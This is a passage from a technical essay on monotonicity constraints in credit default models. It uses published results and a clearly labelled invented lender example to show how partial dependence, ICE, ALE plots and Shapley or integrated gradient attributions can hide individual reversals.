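| Dataset | Borrowers | Inputs constrained | AUC loss | Brier score worse by | AUC loss with directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | about 1,050,000 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
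| German Credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Taiwan card accounts | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcy | about 10,500 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 4% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduce performance. The German figure is too uncertain to be informative, because the test set had only 300 applicants and the interval for XGBoost runs from −1.0% to 3.2%. Results differed much less between libraries than between datasets. CatBoost lost 0.6% on average and the other two lost 0.9%.

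The constraint did the most harm on the Polish companies. Only 4.7% of them went bankrupt, so a model that gave every company an estimate of 4.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.045. The 12.9% is relative to a score lower than that, so the absolute change is less than 0.006. But the model had little room to improve on 0.045, and the constrained models scored 14% to 16% lower on a measure that focuses on how many of the flagged companies really fail.

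Koklev suggests that the loss from constraining a model depends on how many inputs are constrained relative to the sample size. The table fits this suggestion, since Give Me Some Credit has almost the same share of constrained inputs as the Polish data but fourteen times as many records, and its loss is tiny. Five datasets can't settle the matter, though, and the Polish data also differ in that they cover companies. Some of the Polish constraints look doubtful on arithmetic alone. One requires that estimated risk never fall as the ratio of long-term debt to equity rises. A company that owes more than it owns has negative equity, so its ratio is negative. The constraint therefore prevents the model from treating that ratio as riskier than the zero ratio of a company with no long-term debt.

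### What the reversed constraints prove

When every direction was reversed, so that a higher income, for example, could never lower the estimated risk, the average AUC loss rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Koklev takes this as support for the chosen directions. It does show that the constraints restrict the models in practice, and that the chosen directions, taken together, fit the data far better than their opposites.

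Koklev reversed all the constraints at once, so the test doesn't show whether any single one is right. In the Taiwanese data, six of the nine constrained inputs are monthly repayment statuses, which predict default strongly. The others are education, marital status and the credit limit. Koklev required predicted risk never to fall as the limit rises, on the grounds that larger limits mean larger exposure. Hall (2017), in a tutorial notebook on the same accounts, calculated each input's correlation with default, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlations are between 0.19 and 0.32 for the repayment statuses but −0.15 for the credit limit, so people with higher limits tended to default less. The correlation for marital status is also negative, at −0.02, although Koklev's constraint on it is increasing.

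A raw correlation can't prove that Koklev's direction for the limit is wrong, but it makes an error likely, since safer customers tend to get higher limits. The reversed test would not have revealed such an error, because the loss from reversing six strong inputs outweighs any gain from correcting one weaker input. Part of the 1.1% loss on these accounts may come from a mistaken constraint rather than from monotonicity itself.

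The mistake would affect what a lender can say about utilisation. If a customer's limit goes up while the bill stays the same, utilisation falls, but under Koklev's constraint the estimated risk cannot. Hall's notebook sets each direction by the sign of the correlation. The correlations for the six bill amounts are all slightly negative, and the weakest, −0.005, is no larger than chance would produce in 30,000 accounts. A bigger bill with the same limit means higher utilisation, but Hall's model can never raise the estimate. Although both models are monotone in every input their makers constrained, a lender using either would have to be careful about saying "high utilisation raises your risk".

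Reversing or releasing one constraint at a time would be a better check. It would still compare only overall fit, so it could miss a direction that is right for most borrowers but wrong for a particular group.

### The invented lender adds a constraint

The invented lender's thin files are such a group. Suppose again that borrowers default at exactly the rates its formulas give, and that the lender now requires the estimate never to fall as utilisation rises. The closest monotone fit leaves the estimates for ordinary files unchanged and gives every thin file the group's average default rate of 17.5%.

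For a thin file, whose true rate is 20 − 5u percent, this adds a squared error of (2.5 − 5u)². That averages 2.08 squared percentage points over thin files and, since they are 10% of applicants, 0.21 over all applicants. The total variance of the true rates is 14.2, so the constraint loses about 1.5% of the variation. The AUC drops by 0.08%, from 0.6196 to 0.6191, and the Brier score worsens by about 0.02%. On Koklev's scale, this constraint reduces performance as little as the ones on Lending Club.

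The constraint still changes the estimate for nearly every thin-file applicant. Compared with the original model, it lowers the estimate by up to 2.5 points for those using less than half their limit and raises it for those using more than half. Ana, who uses 90% of her limit, goes from 15.5% to 17.5%. The effect over all applicants looks small mainly because only a tenth of them have thin files.

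Whether anyone's decision changes depends on the cutoff, and all these cutoffs are invented too:

- At the lender's actual cutoff of 15%, nothing changes for Ana or almost anyone else. The original model already refused every thin file except one at exactly its limit.
- At 16%, the original model would approve thin-file applicants using at least 80% of their limit, including Ana. The constrained model refuses them all.
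- At 18%, the constrained model approves every thin file. That includes people using less than 40% of their limit, whose true risk is above the cutoff.

This constraint would easily pass the reversed test, even though its direction is wrong for every thin-file applicant. If the lender required instead that the estimate never rise with utilisation, thin files would keep their true line and ordinary files would flatten to 9%. The added error would be 7.5 squared percentage points, 36 times as much as with the chosen direction.

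### Who gains and who loses at Lending Club

In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025), Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in real loans. They fitted XGBoost to Lending Club data with and without monotonicity constraints, taking most of the directions from accepted relationships or basic financial theory. They compared each borrower's two estimates and found that the constraints pulled estimates toward the mean.

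Pooling tends to do this because an average lies between the values it replaces. In the Lending Club study, estimates fell more for people who later defaulted than for people who repaid, and the researchers give this as the reason the constrained model predicted less well.

Two of the researchers, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, write in their article for general readers that the borrowers whose low estimates rose were often younger people with higher incomes. They put the loss of accuracy in the second decimal place. Koklev's AUC loss on loans from the same platform was 0.1%, or at most 0.001. The two studies used different inputs, and Koklev constrained only income, FICO score and the ratio of debt to income, so the loss depends on the constraints as much as on the borrowers.

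Alonso-Robisco and colleagues conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm people's access to credit. This is doubtful as a general claim, because a lender that refuses everyone above a fixed estimate will approve some people whose estimates the constraints lowered and refuse some whose estimates they raised. How a pull toward the mean affects the size of each group depends on how strict the cutoff is. The researchers are also reassured that the two models rely on broadly the same inputs, including loan term, instalment size, income and FICO score. But the invented lender's two models also use the same inputs, and their estimates for Ana still differ by two points.

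### When the data point the other way

Sometimes the data disagree with the constraint because of noise, and the constraint then improves the model. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, fitted an additive model to the Taiwanese accounts using only marital status and the repayment status for April. Without a constraint, it rated customers five or six months behind as safer than customers two or three months behind. Only 122 of the training customers were three or more months late, so the model was fitting a small number of cases. Constraining the repayment status removed the reversal and barely changed accuracy on new customers, which was 81.60% with the constraint and 81.55% without it.

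With all 24 inputs and six constraints, accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance in the sample, because accuracy on the training data barely changed. They may be right, but the drop is more than a quarter of the model's improvement over predicting that no one defaults, which would be correct for about 78% of these customers. Koklev also found a loss on this dataset with all three libraries, and all three intervals exclude zero, although Koklev's constraints include the doubtful one on credit limits.

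The records can also be unfair. Wang and Gupta give the invented example of a model that predicts how highly a recruiter will rate a CV from the candidate's years of experience. The past ratings discriminate against older candidates, so the unconstrained model marks down the most experienced. A constrained model looks less accurate when tested against the same ratings, but that loss is no reason to drop the constraint. The argument applies only partly to credit. Repayment is a recorded fact, so a lender can't dismiss every inconvenient pattern in defaults as prejudice. Earlier lenders' judgments do still affect the data, through inputs such as the credit limit and through the missing records of people they refused.

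Some reversals are real, and the best documented one occurs at zero balance. myFICO's *How do revolving accounts impact my FICO Score?* reports that, in Fair Isaac's analysis, people with no card balance are slightly riskier than people with a small one, although risk otherwise rises with utilisation. A reported balance that drops to zero might therefore lower a score, "holding all else constant", which fits myFICO's advice to let a small balance appear on the record. In a separate article on common questions about scores, FICO says that using 30% of the limit earns more points than using 40% or 50% and fewer than using 20% or 10%, so 30% is not a special threshold, despite the popular advice.

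Fair Isaac has also written on myFICO that a zero balance "is not penalized" and that activity may simply be "rewarded more". In a score built from points, penalizing a zero balance and rewarding activity more are equivalent, because either way the person with no balance ends up with fewer points than the person with a small one. This reversal is smaller than the invented lender's. Fair Isaac's statements concern the step from no balance to some balance, and they don't support a thin-file line that keeps falling all the way to the limit.

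An increasing constraint on utilisation would erase this step by giving people with no balance and people with a small one the same estimate. A lender that wants to keep the step can treat "no balance reported" as a separate yes-or-no input and constrain utilisation only among people who have a balance. This makes the model slightly more complex, and the lender has to add "among people who carry a balance" when it describes the direction. This fix is harder to apply to age. Koklev notes that the effect of age on risk is often U-shaped, and advises leaving it unconstrained unless checks on the data at hand support a single direction.

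### A rule or a finding

A lender can impose a constraint because it believes borrowers behave that way or because it thinks they should be treated that way. The fitted model may be the same in both cases, but the lender can justifiably make different claims about it.

Wang and Gupta defend the second reason. Most work on fairness in machine learning compares outcomes across groups, but they propose rules about how a model may respond to an individual, such as "do not penalize good attributes". They call these rules deontological, meaning that they hold whatever the consequences. For example, a customer who pays a bill sooner should not get a worse score for it, even if a quirk in the records suggests otherwise. Such a rule needs no evidence about defaults. A lender that has built it into its model can promise every applicant that the model follows it, but can't present it as a finding about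 borrowers.

The rule also doesn't guarantee the same ordering for group averages. Suppose a model never gives an applicant from a poor area a lower score than an otherwise identical applicant from a rich one. The average score in poor areas can still be lower if applicants there have worse records on the other inputs. Wang and Gupta prove that, when scores are never negative, the rich areas' average is at most C times the poor areas' average, where C is the largest ratio of any input combination's frequency in rich areas to its frequency in poor ones, leaving out the area input itself. If an excellent record is four times as common among applicants from rich areas and no other combination has a higher ratio, the rule alone allows the rich areas' average to be up to four times as high.

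To present the direction as a finding, a lender has to fit the model without the constraint and check which direction it gives. A small loss in overall AUC, like the invented lender's 0.08%, is not enough evidence. The lender also has to compare the two models within groups where the direction might plausibly differ, such as borrowers with thin files, and each group needs enough defaults for a reversal to show up. Where the constrained curve is flat and the unconstrained one slopes against the required direction, the data disagree with the rule. That may be noise in a group with 122 late payers, but it probably isn't if there are thousands of borrowers and a sensible explanation.

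The invented lender can truthfully promise that using less of a card will never count against anyone. There is a good case for that promise, since the original model raised the estimated default risk of a thin-file customer who paid down a card. But to keep it, the lender ignores Ana's regular card use, which is real evidence in her favour. The lender also can't truthfully tell her that her high utilisation raised her risk. Among borrowers like her, higher utilisation goes with fewer defaults, and the constrained model would estimate her risk at 17.5% whatever share of her limit she used.

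## Average curves that hide individual reversals

The reversal for thin files is easy to spot in the invented example because the model is two short formulas. A boosted model can have thousands of trees, so lenders plot its behaviour instead. The usual plot is the partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. To draw it for utilisation, an analyst takes a sample of applicants, overwrites everyone's utilisation with 0%, leaves their other inputs alone and averages the model's estimates. The analyst then repeats this with 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. For n applicants whose other inputs are z₁ to zₙ, the curve is

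A(u) = (1/n) Σ f(u, zᵢ)

In the invented example, 90% of applicants have ordinary files and 10% have thin ones, so

A(u) = 0.9 × (4 + 10u) + 0.1 × (20 − 5u) = 5.6 + 8.5u percent.

The average curve is a straight line that rises from 5.6% to 14.1%. It does not show that every thin-file applicant's estimate falls from 20% to 15% over the same range.

The slope of an average curve is the average of the individual slopes. If a share q of applicants have estimates that fall at rate r, and everyone else's rise at rate s, the average rises whenever (1 − q)s is greater than qr. With the lender's slopes of 10 and −5, the average would rise as long as thin files made up less than two thirds of applicants. A rising average can therefore hide reversals for any share of applicants short of all of them, if the reversals are weak enough.

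Whether the average rises or falls can also depend on the scale. Suppose that raising utilisation moves one applicant's estimate from 1% to 2% and another's from 50% to 45%. The average probability falls by 2 percentage points. But if the analyst averages log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its inputs, the average rises by 0.25. Each applicant's estimate moves in the same direction on both scales.

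### One curve per applicant

In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing the individual curves that are averaged to produce the partial dependence curve. Each individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows f(u, zᵢ) for one applicant i as u varies. Drawing these curves takes no extra computation because they are already computed for the average.

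In a simulation of 1,000 cases, the outcome rose with one input for about half the cases and fell just as steeply for the rest. The partial dependence curve of a boosted model fitted to these data was almost flat, which suggested that the input did not matter. The individual curves, some rising and some falling, formed an X. A similar pattern appeared in a model of 156 patients in a depression trial. The average prediction was the same for cognitive therapy and an antidepressant, but switching treatment moved individual predictions by up to 3 points either way on the symptom scale. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

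If an input has no interactions, all its individual curves have the same shape and differ only in height, so they never cross. Curves that cross are therefore evidence of an interaction, but not necessarily of a reversal, since two rising curves can cross if one is steeper. Curves can also reverse without crossing, as the invented lender's do. The thin-file line ends at 15%, just above the ordinary line's 14%.

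Centring the curves makes the reversal easy to see. The analyst subtracts each curve's starting value and plots f(u, zᵢ) − f(0, zᵢ), so every curve begins at zero. The curves for ordinary files then rise to +10 points, and those for thin files fall to −5. Colouring the curves by a second input, here file type, shows whose estimates fall.

With thousands of applicants, the plot becomes unreadable, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. Analysts usually plot only a sample, which can miss a small group. A random sample of eleven of the invented lender's applicants would include no thin files 31% of the time. If thin files were 1% of applicants, the sample would include none 90% of the time.

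Another way to reduce the clutter is to summarize how much the curves differ in one number. Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the slopes, and *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a related measure to find interactions. Such numbers can't identify a reversal. The standard deviation of the lender's slopes is 4.5, but it would also be 4.5 if thin files had a slope of +25, in which case nobody's estimate would fall.

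### Applicants who could not exist

Individual curves, like partial dependence, can also include cases that never occur, because both methods change one input while holding the rest fixed. *FINCH* (2025), a paper on plotting interactions, gives the example of a bike-rental model in which changing the month but not the season produces July in winter. In credit models, the inputs can contradict each other arithmetically. If a model uses a borrower's card balance, limit and utilisation, setting utilisation to 90% for someone who owes $500 on a $10,000 limit creates an impossible applicant, since that balance and limit imply 5% utilisation.

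The model still returns an estimate for an applicant whose combination of inputs is absent from the data. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) shows how much such unsupported estimates can distort a partial dependence curve, which averages the model's estimates. Apley fitted a tree with 100 leaves to 200 cases with two nearly equal inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a true outcome of x₁ + x₂². The curve was much too high at low values of x₁ because the average included combinations of low x₁ and high x₂, which never occurred in the data and which the tree badly overestimated.

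Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new datasets with some noise added. In cross-validation, such a network explained about 97% of the variance, yet many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. Good accuracy on real cases doesn't ensure accurate curves, because none of those cases lie in the empty region.

A dip in an individual curve may come from combinations of feature values that no applicant has. The model would still not be monotone, but the dip might never affect anyone. Goldstein and colleagues suggest putting a dot on each curve at the person's actual value, so that readers can see which stretches are supported by data. In their model of wine quality, the curves for many low-alcohol wines fell as pH rose, then turned upward at high pH. The upward stretch had no dots, so the model had probably extrapolated it from wines with more alcohol.

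*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), an advice paper for clinical researchers, recommends against partial dependence plots when inputs are highly correlated, interactions are strong, the dataset is small or the question is causal. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the plots for most inputs in a credit model, because balances, limits and utilisation move together.

### What accumulated local effects repair

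Apley's alternative is the accumulated local effects plot, or ALE plot. The analyst divides utilisation into narrow bands that hold equal numbers of applicants. For each applicant, the model makes one estimate with utilisation at the band's lower edge and one with it at the upper edge, and the analyst takes the difference. The analyst averages these differences within each band and adds up the averages from left to right:

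ALE(u) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(vₖ, zᵢ) − f(vₖ₋₁, zᵢ)] − c

Here vₖ₋₁ and vₖ are the edges of band k, nₖ is the number of applicants in it, the inner sum covers those applicants, and the outer sum runs over the bands up to u. The constant c makes the curve's average zero.

The method moves each applicant's utilisation by no more than the width of one band, so it hardly ever uses impossible applicants. Taking differences also removes the effect of the other inputs. In Apley's example, x₂² appears in both estimates and cancels, leaving only the change in x₁. The ALE curves were close to the truth in all 50 datasets. They also take less computation, since each applicant needs only two estimates. On census records for 30,162 people, an ALE curve took 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve took 9 minutes. The two curves were nearly identical there, so correlated inputs do not always distort partial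 dependence.

An ALE plot is still an average. In the invented example, 90% of the applicants in every band have a slope of 10 and the 10% with thin files have a slope of −5, so the ALE curve is 8.5u − 4.25. This is the partial dependence line shifted down, and it also hides the thin-file reversal.

The two methods give different answers if utilisation and file type are related. Suppose we change the invented example so that all thin-file applicants use less than 12.5% of their limit, spread evenly over that range, while utilisation across all applicants is still spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Thin files then make up 80% of the applicants below 12.5% and none of those above. The model is the same, and borrowers default at exactly the rates it estimates.

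| Invented variation | At 0% utilisation | At 12.5% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate at that utilisation | 16.8% | drops from 16.55% to 5.25% | 14% |
| Partial dependence | 5.6% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| ALE, as a change from 0% | 0 | −0.25 points | +8.5 points |
| Individual curve, ordinary file | 4% | 5.25% | 14% |
| Individual curve, thin file | 20% | 19.4% | 15% |

The partial dependence line has not changed, because it ignores which combinations occur and so includes thin-file applicants at 100% utilisation, although there are none. The ALE curve dips slightly and then climbs, which correctly reflects the average effect of small changes on the people at each level. But no applicant's estimate follows this path, because the dip comes from thin files and the climb from ordinary ones.

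The first row of the table charts default rates by utilisation band, the kind of evidence behind the New York Fed's figures on maxed-out borrowers. It describes borrowers, and would look the same whatever model the lender used, or none. In this variation it starts high because of who is in the lowest band. Anyone who read it as the model's response to utilisation would conclude that using 13% of a limit instead of 12% cuts the estimate by two thirds. Averaging the model's estimates for the people in each band gives what Apley calls a marginal plot, which mixes up the effects of related inputs in the same way. In the original example, where utilisation and file type are unrelated, the default-rate chart, the partial dependence curve and the ALE curve all have the same shape, so comparing them would not reveal the thin-file reversal either.

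Analysts can also draw an ALE plot for two inputs together, which could expose an interaction like the lender's. These plots show only what remains after subtracting each input's own curve, so a reader who doesn't add those curves back can report a reversal that the model doesn't have. In Apley's census model of who earns over $50,000, the joint plot for age and working hours fell by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their hours went from 35 to 80 a week, but adding back the curve for hours showed that the model's output rose by about 0.6.

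### How accurate the curves are

All these plots are estimates from a sample. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) measured their errors on simulated data, where the true curves are known. In one test, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and the true function was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂. With 1,250 cases and a well-tuned XGBoost model, the mean squared error for x₁ was 0.28 for the partial dependence curve and 0.016 for the ALE curve, each measured against that method's own true curve. An additive model with pairwise interactions, whose form suited the true function, had a partial dependence error of only 0.005. XGBoost probably did worse because trees extrapolate badly into regions without data. Its partial dependence error was still about 0.18 with 10,000 cases.

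ALE curves need more data than partial dependence curves, because each band holds only a fraction of the cases. When Heiß and colleagues drew the curves from 250 held-out cases out of 1,250, the ALE error nearly tripled, while the partial dependence error rose by 7%. They found that drawing the curves from the training data added almost no bias. For a small group such as thin files, a lender that sets aside a test sample may have too few cases left for a stable ALE curve. The simulations had at most seven inputs and two types of model, so the errors for a real credit model could be quite different.

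Averaging can hide reversals even when the curve is estimated perfectly. In the same test function, each case's slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂, which is negative for the 16% of cases where x₂ is below −1. The true partial dependence curve is still a straight rising line, but the true ALE curve falls at low values of x₁ because cases with a low x₂ are concentrated there.

### How credit researchers use the curves

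Koklev plotted average and individual curves for XGBoost models with and without monotonicity constraints. Without constraints, estimated risk dips at some points as repayment status worsens in the model of the Taiwanese card accounts, and it wobbles as the FICO score rises in the Lending Club model. The constraints remove the dips and reduce the wobbles. Koklev calls the dips spurious, which is plausible because few customers are many months behind. But the plot alone cannot establish this, since a constraint would also remove the invented lender's thin-file decline, which is real in that example.

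Koklev recommends drawing both kinds of curve before choosing constraints, to find inputs for which a single direction is implausible, and comparing them again after fitting. The individual curves matter most in this comparison. The invented lender's constraint changes the partial dependence curve from 5.6 + 8.5u to 5.35 + 9u, a shift of at most a quarter of a point, but it moves thin-file estimates by up to 2.5 points.

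An early example of this check is Hall's monotone XGBoost model of the Taiwanese accounts. Its estimates stay low for customers up to one month late, jump at two months and then level off. In the accompanying notebook, Hall plots individual curves for eleven customers, chosen at the lowest, the highest and every tenth percentile of estimated risk. The average estimated risk falls from 26.7% at a credit limit of NT$10,000 to 19.0% at the highest limits, and none of the eleven curves rises. Choosing customers by estimated risk would also work for the invented lender, because its riskiest applicant always has a thin file.

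The XGBoost model was constrained to follow these directions, so the plots only confirm that the constraints worked. Hall suggests that the slight fall in estimated risk as the latest bill grows could reflect wealthier people who spend a lot and repay reliably. He may be right, but the constraint would have kept the curve from rising even if he were wrong.

The spacing of the points matters too. Hall used 20 evenly spaced credit limits, and 15 of them are above NT$240,000, so most of the plot's width describes the customers with limits that high, who are at most a quarter of the total. Hall warns that the estimates above about NT$500,000 may rest on very small samples. Spacing the points so that equal numbers of customers fall between them avoids this problem.

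### What each plot lets a lender say

Each plot supports a different sentence about the invented lender in its original form.

| Plot | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Default rate by utilisation band | "Past borrowers who used more of their limit defaulted more often." |
| Partial dependence curve | "If we gave all our applicants the same utilisation and raised it from 0% to 100%, the model's average estimate would rise from 5.6% to 14.1%." |
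| ALE plot | "Among applicants at any given utilisation, a small increase raises the model's estimate on average." |
| Ana's individual curve | "With Ana's other details unchanged, the model's estimate would fall from 20% to 15% as her utilisation went from 0% to 100%." |
| Many individual curves | "Among the applicants we plotted, the estimate rose with utilisation for every ordinary file and fell for every thin one." |

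The first three sentences are true, but a lender could shorten any of them to "high utilisation raises your risk", which is false for Ana. The lender could have seen this only in the last two plots, and in the last one only if the sample included someone with a thin file. Even many rising curves do not prove a one-way relation, because a single falling curve would disprove it, provided that the fall is not an artefact of the plotting.

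## Reading a direction from feature attributions

A lender that has to explain one decision usually wants a single number for each input, not a curve. An attribution is the part of the gap between the applicant's estimate and a reference estimate that a method assigns to one input. For Ana, a standard method assigns +0.7 percentage points to her utilisation and +4.95 to her thin file. In the invented lender's original model, lowering her utilisation would raise her estimate, although readers may naturally take the plus sign to mean that her utilisation raises her risk and that lowering it would help.

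### How a Shapley value divides an estimate

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. Participants join one at a time, each is credited with the resulting change in the total, and the rule averages these credits over every possible order of joining. When analysts apply the rule to a model, the inputs are the participants. Each input takes its value from a reference until it joins, and then takes the applicant's own value. The reference can be a single applicant, usually called the baseline, or the whole population, in which case the analyst averages the model's estimates over everyone's values.

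When the population is the reference, Ana's calculation starts from the average estimate, 9.85%, and ends at her own, 15.5%. Setting only utilisation to her value, 0.9, gives 13.25%, which is the partial dependence curve's value at 0.9. Setting only file type to hers, thin, gives 17.5%, the average for thin files.

| Order (invented figures) | Change when utilisation is set | Change when file type is set |
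|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 9.85% to 13.25%: +3.4 | 13.25% to 15.5%: +2.25 |
| File type first | 17.5% to 15.5%: −2.0 | 9.85% to 17.5%: +7.65 |
| Shapley value (average) | +0.7 | +4.95 |

The two values add up to 5.65, which is exactly the gap between 15.5% and 9.85%. For a model with d inputs, the general formula for input j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the estimate when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 20 inputs, each input has more than half a million such sets, so the software has to sample them or exploit the structure of the model.

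### What the plus sign means for Ana

If Ana used 10% of her limit instead of 90%, the attribution to her utilisation would fall by 1.4 points, from +0.7 to −0.7. But her estimate would rise from 15.5% to 19.5%, because the model's estimate for thin files is higher at lower utilisation. The attribution to her thin file would rise by 5.4 points, from +4.95 to +10.35, more than offsetting the fall.

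Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, who work at the bank Wells Fargo and propose the method for explaining refusals, derive a formula for two interacting inputs that shows where the wrong sign comes from. For the invented lender it becomes

attribution of utilisation = (u − u_ref) × [10 − 15 × (t + t_ref) / 2]

The part in square brackets is the slope of the estimate at a file type halfway between the applicant's and the reference's. Ana has t = 1 and the population average is 0.1, so the method uses the slope at t = 0.55, which is +1.75. No applicant has t = 0.55. Ana's own slope is −5, but the positive slope for ordinary files outweighs it.

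This can also mislead an analyst who looks for a direction in the common way, by plotting everyone's attributions against their utilisation. The invented lender's plot would show two rising lines, a steep one for ordinary files and a shallow one for thin files, although every thin-file estimate falls as utilisation rises. With the ordinary slope unchanged, the thin-file line would slope down only if the estimate for thin files dropped by more than 8.2 points between an unused card and a full one.

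The choice of reference changes the result, and can reverse it:

| Reference for Ana (invented) | Its estimate | Her utilisation | Her thin file |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, averaged | 9.85% | +0.7 | +4.95 |
| Ordinary file, 20% utilisation | 6% | +1.75 | +7.75 |
| Thin file, 20% utilisation | 19% | −3.5 | 0 |
| Thin file, 100% utilisation | 15% | +0.5 | 0 |

In the last two rows only utilisation differs between Ana and the reference, so the attribution is the difference between two of the model's estimates. Even then, a reader can't tell the direction from the sign without knowing whether the applicant is above or below the reference. The last row has a plus sign because Ana uses less of her limit than the reference does, and using more would lower her estimate.

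Lenders commonly choose a reference with near-ideal values, according to Nair and colleagues. In the invented example, that would be someone with an ordinary file, and the comparison would give Ana's utilisation the wrong sign. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, suggest that a refused borrower's reference should match them on everything they cannot change. Ana's file will stay thin for a while, so their advice leads to the last two rows.

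### Integrated gradients

The Shapley calculation switches inputs from the reference value to the applicant's value in one jump. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving all the inputs together, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the applicant x. At each point on the line, the analyst measures the slope of the output with respect to input j, then averages these slopes and multiplies by the distance that input has moved:

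IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xⱼ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

These integrated gradients also add up to the difference between the two outputs. Software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 slope calculations, which takes far less computation than covering every order of inputs in a large network. The method needs a model with usable slopes, so it doesn't work for boosted trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps.

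Integrated gradients along the path from the ordinary file with 20% utilisation to Ana's file give +1.75 and +7.75. These match the Shapley values because the lender's formula has no term more complex than a product of two inputs. The path passes through hypothetical applicants whose files are 30% or 60% thin, and the formula still returns a number for them.

The two methods give different attributions for other functions, such as the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of zero for both inputs and applicant values of 1 and 3, integrated gradients attribute the entire output of 1 to the smaller input, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

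### Do attributions respect a monotone model?

The invented lender's original model is not monotone. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023), a sequel to Chen's work with Ye on monotone credit models, tested whether attributions from both methods are more reliable when the model is monotone.

Baseline Shapley values keep the order within one input. If the model never falls as input 1 rises, then raising an applicant's input 1, with the baseline and everything else fixed, never lowers its attribution. The proof is short. The attribution is a weighted average of differences of the form

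f(x₁, others) − f(x′₁, others),

where each of the other inputs has either the applicant's value or the baseline's. Raising x₁ leaves the second term alone and cannot lower the first, because the model is monotone for every combination of the other inputs. All the weights are positive, so the average cannot fall. The result also holds with a population as reference, since that only averages over many baselines. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies the same guarantee to the tone of words in financial text, where "strong" should earn a larger attribution than "stable".

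Integrated gradients do not have this property. For f = xy/(x + y) with a baseline of zero and y fixed at 1, raising x from 1 to 3 increases the output from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the attribution of x from 0.25 to 0.19. This happens because raising x changes the straight line along which the method measures slopes. The slope in x is 1/4 everywhere on the line to (1, 1) but only 1/16 on the line to (3, 1), so the attribution of x falls from 1 × 1/4 to 3 × 1/16. The attribution of y rises from 0.25 to 0.56, although y hasn't changed. The Shapley value of x, by contrast, rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

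The two methods' results reverse for the pairwise condition, which requires a longer delay in payment to count at least as much as a shorter one. Here Shapley values can give the wrong order where integrated gradients give the right one. Chen's example is f = log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ counts longer delays and x₂ counts shorter ones. For a borrower with four longer delays and one shorter one, the Shapley values are about 2.66 and 1.25. That is 0.67 per longer delay and 1.25 for the shorter one, so a reader could conclude that the shorter delay is nearly twice as bad. The average for the longer delays is low because the logarithm flattens out, so each additional delay adds less to f. Integrated gradients give 3.19 and 0.72, or 0.80 per longer delay and 0.72 for the shorter one.

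| If the model is monotone in the relevant sense | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an input never lowers its attribution | Always | Can fail |
| An input above its baseline never gets a negative attribution | Always | Always |
| A graver event never gets less per event than a milder one | Can fail | Always |

*Why Groups Matter* (2024) proposes giving related inputs, such as the number of late payments and the amount owed on them, a single attribution. This avoids splitting the effect of one problem across several attributions, but the lender can no longer tell a borrower whether the number of late payments or the amount owed mattered more.

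If an attribution breaks a rule marked "always" in the table, the model violates the corresponding condition. An attribution that follows the rule does not show that the model meets the condition. Chen found a violation in a small neural network trained on the *Give Me Some Credit* data. For a borrower with three payments at least 90 days late and one in each category of shorter delay, integrated gradients attributed less per payment to the 90-day payments than to the 60-to-89-day payment, so the network violates the pairwise condition.

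A rising attribution does not show that the model's prediction is also rising. When Chen added a second payment that was 30 to 59 days late to the same borrower's record, the network's predicted probability of default fell by 0.015, but the Shapley value for such payments rose. The integrated gradient fell, though it can also fall in a monotone model, so a fall does not establish that the model violates monotonicity. Chen concludes that it is better to start from a monotone model than to rely on attributions to find the faults in an unconstrained one.

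Even in a monotone model, a feature's attribution does not necessarily measure the effect of changing that feature. Under the invented lender's constraint, the estimate for every thin file is 17.5%, whatever its utilisation. Ana has a thin file, yet her utilisation receives an attribution of +1.8 points, up from +0.7 before the constraint. Setting her utilisation to 0.9 raises the average estimate by 3.6 points if her file type is not yet set and by nothing if it is, and the Shapley value is the mean of the two. The lender could correctly report that attribution to Ana, but changing her utilisation would not change her estimate.

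### When inputs move together

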